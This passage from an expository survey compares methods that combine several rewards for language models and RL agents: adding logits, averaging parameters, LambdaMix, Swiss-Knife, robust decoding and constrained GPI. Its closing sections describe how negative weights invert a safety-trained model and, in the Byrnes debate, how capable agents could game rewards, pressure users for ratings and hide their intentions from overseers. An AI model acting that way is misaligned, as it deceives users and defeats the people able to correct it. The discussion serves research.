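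He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, report much stronger results for a version called MOC. Its training raises the weighted reward and penalises the model when the average rewards are far from the weights themselves. They trained Llama models on eleven weightings and measured the hypervolume (higher is better), which is the area of reward pairs that at least one of a method's results matches or beats on both rewards. Across two pairs of rewards, MOC averaged 12.2, rewarded soups 7.5, and separate models for five weightings 7.9. Five results usually cover less area than eleven, but MOC's lead over the separate models is large enough to suggest that those models were also far from optimal.

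He and colleagues then tried four random sets of weightings that were not in the training set and saw no obvious loss of quality. With two rewards, this was a fairly easy test, because no new weighting could be more than 0.05 from one used in training.

### Recent comparisons

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, compared methods on five rewards. Their method, HoE, compresses single-reward models into adapters, adds merged adapters for some intermediate weightings, and trains small router networks to choose among them. The prompting method they tested was Rewards-in-Context, which trains on example responses and puts desired reward scores, rather than weights, in the prompt. They report the plain average of the five scores, even when the user's weights are unequal. The table instead combines the scores using the weights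 in its first column.

| Weights: helpfulness, correctness and coherence / complexity and verbosity | Averaged parameters | Added logits | Scores in the prompt | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 each / 0.2 each | 58.2 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.17 each / 0.25 each | 55.5 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| 0.11 each / 0.33 each | 51.6 | 53.8 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Adding logits beats parameter averaging by about two points in every row. When the weights are equal, prompting is about a point ahead of adding logits, but the two are nearly level in the other rows.

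Karouzos and Aletras (2026) make the broadest recent comparison in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, resembles CLP but trains only one small adapter per reward and leaves the base model unchanged. They tested it in November 2026 on four models and two main tasks. One task balances helpfulness against harmlessness, and the other balances solving mathematics problems correctly against following instructions about format, length or wording. The table shows the hypervolume, which is comparable only within a task.

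| Task and model | Averaged adapters | Weights in the prompt | HoE | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless, Olmo 3 7B | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Helpful and harmless, Qwen3 4B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Helpful and harmless, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Helpful and harmless, Qwen3.6 27B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics, Olmo 3 7B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
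| Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.6 27B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

LambdaMix beats plain averaging in every row, with half as many training responses in total. Prompting does better than averaging for helpfulness and harmlessness on the three Qwen models, but worse in all four mathematics rows. The researchers' adaptation of MOC scores below plain averaging in all eight rows, which is hard to reconcile with the results of He and colleagues. However, the adaptation uses a different training algorithm, so it may not represent the original fairly.

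Karouzos and Aletras also tested why training the adapters together helps. With Qwen3.5 9B, they first varied the adapter mixture while keeping the reward weights equal, then varied the reward weights while keeping the mixture fixed. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the hypervolume fell from 0.87 to 0.81 and 0.80 respectively, and changing the user's weights hardly affected the responses. The benefit therefore depends on training each mixture on its own weighting. Most training updates used weightings near (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), yet in tests at eleven evenly spaced weightings, raising a reward's weight almost always raised its average score. Single responses were less predictable. For a question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8 as the weight moved from harmlessness to helpfulness.

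On a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details, plain averaging scored 0.42 with the 9B model, while the standard version of LambdaMix scored 0.39. A version that did not put the rewards on a common scale scored 0.44. Each of the three tasks had only two rewards, and the comparison did not include adding the logits of separately trained models.

### The three approaches side by side

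A developer who adds logits or averages parameters can add another reward later by training one more model, while a model trained on many weightings usually has to be retrained on all the rewards.

| | Adding logits | Averaging parameters | Training on many weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | One per reward | One per reward | One |
| Memory | All models, or one base model with an adapter per reward | One network per weighting in use, plus the stored originals | One network; CLP and LambdaMix also store some parameters for each reward |
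| Cost per token | One model run per reward | One model run | One model run |
| Architecture requirements | Same tokenizer | Same architecture and starting parameters | None for prompting; the others need access to the model's parameters |
| Guarantee | Optimal for complete responses if every model is optimal under the same KL penalty; not when choosing token by token | None in general; near-optimal in a simplified case | None in practice; optimal only if one network can represent the best policy for every weighting and training finds it |
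| Weightings not seen in training | Accepts any weighting; errors grow with negative coefficients | Accepts any weighting; often weaker at intermediate ones and can fail with negative coefficients | Good between training weightings in tests with two rewards; little evidence outside that range |

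## Reward scales, flawed features and human control of the weights

Two rewards that a user weights equally often don't count equally, because one reward's scores vary more than the other's. The features may also fail to measure what the user cares about, and the user may not know the right weights or may choose harmful ones.

### How a reward's spread changes its influence

Suppose the scores of typical responses have a standard deviation of 5 points for helpfulness and 1 point for harmlessness. Compared with a second response, the first is one standard deviation better on helpfulness and two standard deviations worse on harmlessness. The differences are therefore +5 and −2 points. At equal weights, the first response wins by

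0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

Measured in standard deviations, the differences are +1 and −2, and the first response loses:

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

A reward's influence on the ranking is roughly proportional to its weight times its spread. With equal weights, helpfulness has 83% of the influence here, and harmlessness needs a weight of 0.83 for the two to have equal influence.

The spread of a learned reward's scores has little to do with the reward's importance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the more consistently people choose one response over another, the larger the difference in reward. A reward for correct spelling, on which most people agree, could therefore outweigh a reward for tact. The usual remedy is to subtract each reward's average and divide by its standard deviation before applying the weights. Only the division changes the ranking, because subtracting the same number from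 every response's score doesn't change their order.

### Rescaling rewards in Swiss-Knife

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, September 2026) rescales the rewards at each step as a language model writes a response. It uses three adapters, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on a 7-billion-parameter model.

1. A smaller model proposes seven continuations.
2. Each adapter scores every continuation by how much more likely it makes the text than the base model does, averaged over the tokens.
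3. For each adapter, the program subtracts the average of the seven scores and divides by their standard deviation. It then adds up the results using the user's weights.
4. The continuations meet in pairs over five rounds. A continuation's chance of winning depends on its weighted score and on how likely the smaller model finds it. The chance moves towards 50% when the adapters are uncertain.
5. The program draws one continuation at random, favouring those with high ratings and high weighted scores.

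The raw scores had typical standard deviations of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Karmakar and colleagues calculate that without rescaling, equal weights would give honesty only about 9% of the influence. They tested this on 60 prompts with seven weightings each, using a language model as judge.

| | Quality | Honesty | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| With rescaling | 0.792 | 0.660 | 0.963 |
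| Without rescaling | 0.596 | 0.414 | 0.971 |

Honesty dropped most and safety hardly changed, as expected from the spreads. But the test also removed the rescaling between the tournament ratings and the weighted scores in the final draw. The ratings then outweighed the scores by a factor of more than 500, so the differences between the three rewards may not be the only cause of the drop.

Rescaling did not give users much control either. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 reached by two mixed weightings. Across the seven weightings, the correlation between a goal's weight and its score was 0.21, which is not statistically significant. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that the method can reach only a small range of outcomes once all three adapters contribute.

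In the main comparison, with 120 prompts, Swiss-Knife scored 0.800 for quality, compared with 0.696 for the unguided model. It was also slightly more honest, slightly less safe and much slower, generating 2.1 tokens per second compared with 24.5. Adding the logits of separate models gave the highest safety score, 0.991, but the combined model refused two thirds of the prompts and scored only 0.348 for quality. Adding logits worked much better in earlier studies, so this result may be specific to these models or settings.

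### What the pairwise comparisons add

Karmakar and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for comparing continuations in pairs. Comparing them this way cancels any constant that a reward model adds to all its scores, and small errors in the scores change the final probabilities only gradually. By contrast, a program that always picks the highest score can switch between two nearly tied continuations because of a tiny error.

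Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which one is highest, and the gradual response comes from the random draw at the end. A random draw based directly on the weighted scores would therefore have both properties without a tournament.

The experimental support is also limited. On 125 prompts that tested harmlessness, judged toxicity was 0.047 with the tournament and 0.089 with a version in which the higher score always won. This suggests that small differences in score deserve less trust, but it doesn't show that a tournament beats a direct random draw. Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the continuations gave results about as good as before, so the estimates seem to carry little information about which scores are wrong.

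Rescaling within each small batch has a drawback for safety. If two continuations have harmlessness scores of 5.00 and 5.01, and another two have scores of 5 and −20, both pairs have the same difference after rescaling, so a dangerous continuation is penalized no more than a trivially worse one. Dividing by a standard deviation measured once over many prompts would put the rewards on a common scale and still preserve the large penalty. Rescaling also doesn't always improve results. On the privacy task Karouzos and Aletras used to test LambdaMix, the version without a common scale did slightly better.

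### Missing and mismeasured features

Even perfectly scaled weights apply only to the listed features. Suppose the route example has a second middle road with totals of (7.1, 7), which passes a hospital and wakes the patients. If noise is not a feature, this road scores higher than the original middle road under every weighting with a positive weight on speed. A vehicle choosing between the two would wake the patients to gain a tenth of a point of speed.

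If a feature is measured incorrectly, increasing its weight can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose the junction also leads to an alley that a faulty sensor rates as very safe.

| Route | Speed | Measured safety | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle road | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Alley | 3 | 12 | 2 |

The vehicle takes the alley whenever the weight on safety is above 0.44. A user who raises this weight from 0.4 to 0.8 therefore lowers the true safety from 7 to 2. More thorough optimisation makes this worse because it is more likely to find whichever route the sensor overrates.

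The most direct remedy is to correct the faulty feature or add the missing one. Barreto and colleagues point out that a designer can easily add hand-made features, such as safety or factuality, to those their reward-feature model learns from human choices. Adding a feature takes more work in a system with stored policies, because the agent has to learn new successor features for every policy and none of those policies has been trained to pursue the new feature.

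### Combining two rewards that disagree

If a designer doesn't know which feature or weight is wrong, a second source of evidence can help. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what an agent should do when two learned rewards conflict. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in to temptation. At least one of the two learned rewards is wrong, and the agent can't tell which.

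Adding the two rewards hides this uncertainty. In another of their examples, an assistant can book four flights for Alice.

| Flight | Score from what Alice says | Score from her past choices | Score from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

Alice's stated preferences imply weights of −1 on dollars and −9 on hours, while her past choices imply −9 and −1. The $2 flight is best under the average of the two rewards, but not under either one alone. Since each of the four flights is best for some weighting between these two, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the assistant should stay uncertain and ask Alice.

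Multitask inverse reward design produces a range of plausible rewards from two given rewards. It simulates some episodes with an agent that optimises the first reward and others with an agent that optimises the second, in random proportions. It then infers one reward that, when optimised, would produce the same average feature totals as these episodes. Repeating this with different proportions gives the range.

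They prove that an agent following any reward in the range earns at least as much true reward as an agent following the worse of the two original rewards. This holds because the agent's feature totals are a weighted average of the two original agents' totals, as they are when choosing randomly among policies. The proof assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so the guarantee covers bad weights in one source but not a feature missing from both.

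A second version of the method allows for errors in individual features. It considers every combination in which each feature's weight comes from one source or the other, up to 2ⁿ combinations for n features. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the versions in a small simulated kitchen with a limited supply of flour. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. The first version made dough, which suited both cake and toast. The second kept the flour, because the sources could be wrong about both cake and toast, in which case pasta would be best.

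The second version is more cautious but gets less done. The better choice depends on whether the designer trusts the behaviour that both sources recommend. In both versions, the agent subtracts a penalty from an action's value if the action would reduce the reward it could still earn under other plausible reward functions. It can start on an ambitious plan and stop to ask for guidance just before an irreversible step.

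### Which traits agents learn to pursue

A policy can pursue the wrong features even when its reward is correct. If every red object in training is a cross, an agent rewarded for reaching red crosses could learn to seek red things, crosses or both. Brown and Young studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using agents that find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in sequence. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

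The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects, with one score per object, correctly predicted for 90% of the remaining pairs which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After training on a second goal, agents still valued traits of the first, even when the second goal lacked them.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its traits. Training raises the values of the goal's traits, some faster than others, until their sum is high enough. Suppose the network learns shape four times as fast as colour and stops when a red cross has a value of 5. The cross shape then has a value of 4 and the colour red has a value of 1. Given a blue cross and a red ring, the agent would pick the cross about 95% of the time.

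The model also explains why learning about one feature can block later learning about another. An agent that already values red highly needs to add little value for a red cross, so it learns little about crosses. Brown and Young found this effect in their agents. But a version of the model that left out the order of training fit the data almost as well, so order accounted for only a small part of the differences between agents.

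The weights used in training may therefore not describe what a stored policy pursues in a new environment. A policy trained only on safety could have learned to seek quiet streets, if the safe streets in training were always quiet. Successor features learned on the same streets would not reveal this mistake, but training and testing in places where streets can be safe without being quiet, or quiet without being safe, could reveal it.

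The experiment used one type of image-processing network in one kind of maze, with one training run per sequence of goals. The preference for shape may be specific to that type of network. A simple sum of trait values predicted behaviour, which is more encouraging, but the objects were simple combinations of a colour and a shape.

### Decoding for the worst-case weights

When the features are sound but the weights are unknown, a system can prepare for the least favourable weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* treats this as a game. One player chooses how the model continues the text, and the other chooses weights that make the result look as bad as possible. With a separate value model for each reward, the worst-case weights are those that minimise

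log E[exp(λ × w·V)],

where V is the list of predicted rewards for a continuation, λ is the steering strength, and the average is over the base model's continuations. This is a convex problem with one unknown per reward, so a computer can solve it quickly at every step.

In the example of the locked door, with λ = 1, the worst-case weights are 0.39 on helpfulness and 0.61 on harmlessness.

| First token | Predicted helpfulness and harmlessness | Guided at equal weights | Guided at worst-case weights |
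|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 4 and 0 | 33% | 22% |
| Call | 3 and 3 | 54% | 56% |
| Sorry | 0 and 4 | 13% | 22% |

With equal weights, the expected rewards are 2.9 for helpfulness and 2.1 for harmlessness. With the worst-case weights, both are about 2.6. To save time, the practical version samples 16 continuations of 16 tokens each, calculates the weights from them, and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value.

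The researchers tested the method with Gemma 2 2B on helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if the lower of its two rewards was higher than the lower of the two rewards for the base model's response. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same kind of guidance with equal weights. Its lead over equal weights was larger in some tests scored by reward models. The method also beat equal weights with up to ten rewards, though both did worse as the number of rewards grew.

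Calculating the weights added less than 5% to the time guidance takes. Guidance itself is slow, at 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens. A model trained to imitate the guided responses took 0.32 seconds and still won 57.9% of the time.

The worst case depends on how the rewards are scaled. Subtracting 10 from every harmlessness score doesn't change people's preferences between responses, but it makes harmlessness look like the worst-served goal at every step. In the example, all the weight moves to harmlessness and "Sorry" becomes the most likely first token, at 63%. The rewards therefore need a meaningful common scale, such as improvement over the base model's average response. Raising the lowest reward also doesn't guarantee that it reaches an acceptable level.

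### Minimum levels and risk in GPI

Because successor features predict each feature separately, a user can set a minimum level for a feature. Suppose that in the route example a user wants as much speed as possible with at least 5 units of safety, and the vehicle has stored the policy M, which takes the middle road. A constrained version of GPI first rules out actions for which no stored policy has a predicted safety of at least 5, then compares the remaining actions on speed.

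At the start, this rules out action a. Action b gives no speed, while c followed by M gives 7, so the vehicle goes to the junction and takes the middle road. On longer trips, it would also have to lower the minimum by the safety it has already collected.

Another version turns the minimum into a weight. It scores each choice by

speed + λ × (safety − 5)

and raises λ until the chosen behaviour meets the minimum. In the route example, the vehicle switches from a to the middle road when λ exceeds 0.43. This requires only ordinary GPI with a changing weight, but it inherits the limits of linear weights. If the middle road scores (4, 4) and the minimum is 3, the vehicle switches directly from a to b as λ rises. Ruling out actions would still find the middle road, as long as a stored policy takes it.

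Both versions use averages, so a single episode can still fall below the minimum. A risk-aware version of GPI also accounts for how much the return varies, by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average return. If Σ is the covariance matrix of a policy's feature totals, the variance of its return under the weights w is wᵀΣw, so the agent can evaluate the risk of an old policy under new weights without running the policy again.

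For example, suppose a road gives totals of either (9, 5) or (5, 9) with equal probability. At equal weights, the return is always 7, so its variance is zero. For a user who cares only about speed, the average is also 7, but the variance is 4. If that user is cautious, they may prefer a road that always gives 6.5 units of speed.

Learning Σ takes more data than learning ψ, and rare accidents may never appear in that data. The ordinary guarantee for GPI also doesn't apply directly, because the variance of an episode is not the sum of the variances of its steps. For severe harms, a separate check that blocks certain actions regardless of their score is easier to verify than a large penalty.

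### Who sets the weights

Adjustable weights let an overseer change a system's goal without retraining it. In Swiss-Knife, replacing an adapter takes 0.05 milliseconds. With successor features, an overseer can also check the predicted feature totals of each stored policy before applying new weights. GPI can switch between policies along the way, so these totals don't fully predict what it will do. GPI's guarantee covers only the weighted sum, so the safety total could be lower than under any stored policy if a higher speed total makes up for it.

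The same flexibility allows misuse. When Shi and colleagues lowered the weight of a safety-trained model from 0 to −4, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. A model that has learned to avoid harmful text has also learned to recognise it, so subtracting its predictions reverses the effect of its training. A provider that runs the models on its own servers can reject negative weights, but it cannot enforce this once people have copies of the separate models.

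Rejecting negative weights is not enough, because a weight of zero also removes the protection. A small positive minimum may not be enough either. In the route example, a weight of 0.25 on safety still sends the vehicle down route a, which provides no safety. Providers who want to guarantee a level of safety therefore need to limit the outcome as well as the weight.

When a system adapts to each user, it also matters who may change the weights. Barreto and colleagues argue for personal weights and show that identifying the user before choosing a response can never lower the expected share of satisfied users.

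This share counts only the person who receives each answer. An answer that flatters a user's prejudices or helps the user deceive someone may satisfy that user but harm others. Users could set the weights for matters of taste, such as length and tone, while the provider or a public authority sets limits on features that affect other people. This separation works best with named features, since a learned feature can mix tone with honesty.

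### The dispute over user-guided rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 book chapter, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a much more ambitious use of adjustable rewards. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable signals such as costs, exam results and health data. A neural network would select and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and step count.

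The user's satisfaction would adjust the combination. Silver has said in an interview that a system told to make paperclips could detect people's distress and change its reward before it did too much damage. He added that he does not claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe needs a lot of research.

Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan would fail with highly capable agents. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a machine that shakes it. One rewarded for the user's satisfaction could pressure the user into giving good ratings. If every combination of the signals rewards some dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among combinations doesn't help.

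Byrnes also doubts that feedback would arrive in time. Developers now fix bad behaviour by turning an agent off, changing its reward and training it again. A sufficiently capable agent could foresee this and hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Its learned values might also differ from its reward in situations that never occurred in training, as with the agents in the mazes. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, but he thinks it would also prevent the long-term planning that makes such agents useful.

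Silver and Sutton's proposal is most convincing where harm is visible and reversible and the agent cannot influence the feedback. An assistant that recommends too much exercise would soon draw complaints, and lowering the weights on exercise would fix the problem. Byrnes's argument concerns agents that can prevent the complaints or act before anyone notices. The proposal as it stands does not handle such agents, because better weights cannot repair signals that the agent can manipulate.

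However, his claim that every combination would be dangerous comes from an argument about very strong optimisation, not from experiments. He doesn't apply it in the same way to current language models, which learn much of their behaviour from human text. A KL penalty keeps a trained model close to that behaviour, but this protection weakens as reinforcement learning moves the model further away.

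A commenter on the essay suggests that developers may have to solve reward gaming anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes agrees that ordinary trial and error can train away obvious lying and cheating, but he worries about agents that hide what they are doing.

Capable agents may also not have explicit features and weights at all. An agent trained on many tasks, each described in its prompt, could learn predictions similar to successor features without anyone designing them. This might work better than a hand-built system, as learned methods often have. But developers would still have to decide what feedback to train the agent on, and overseers would no longer have a list of weights to inspect or change.
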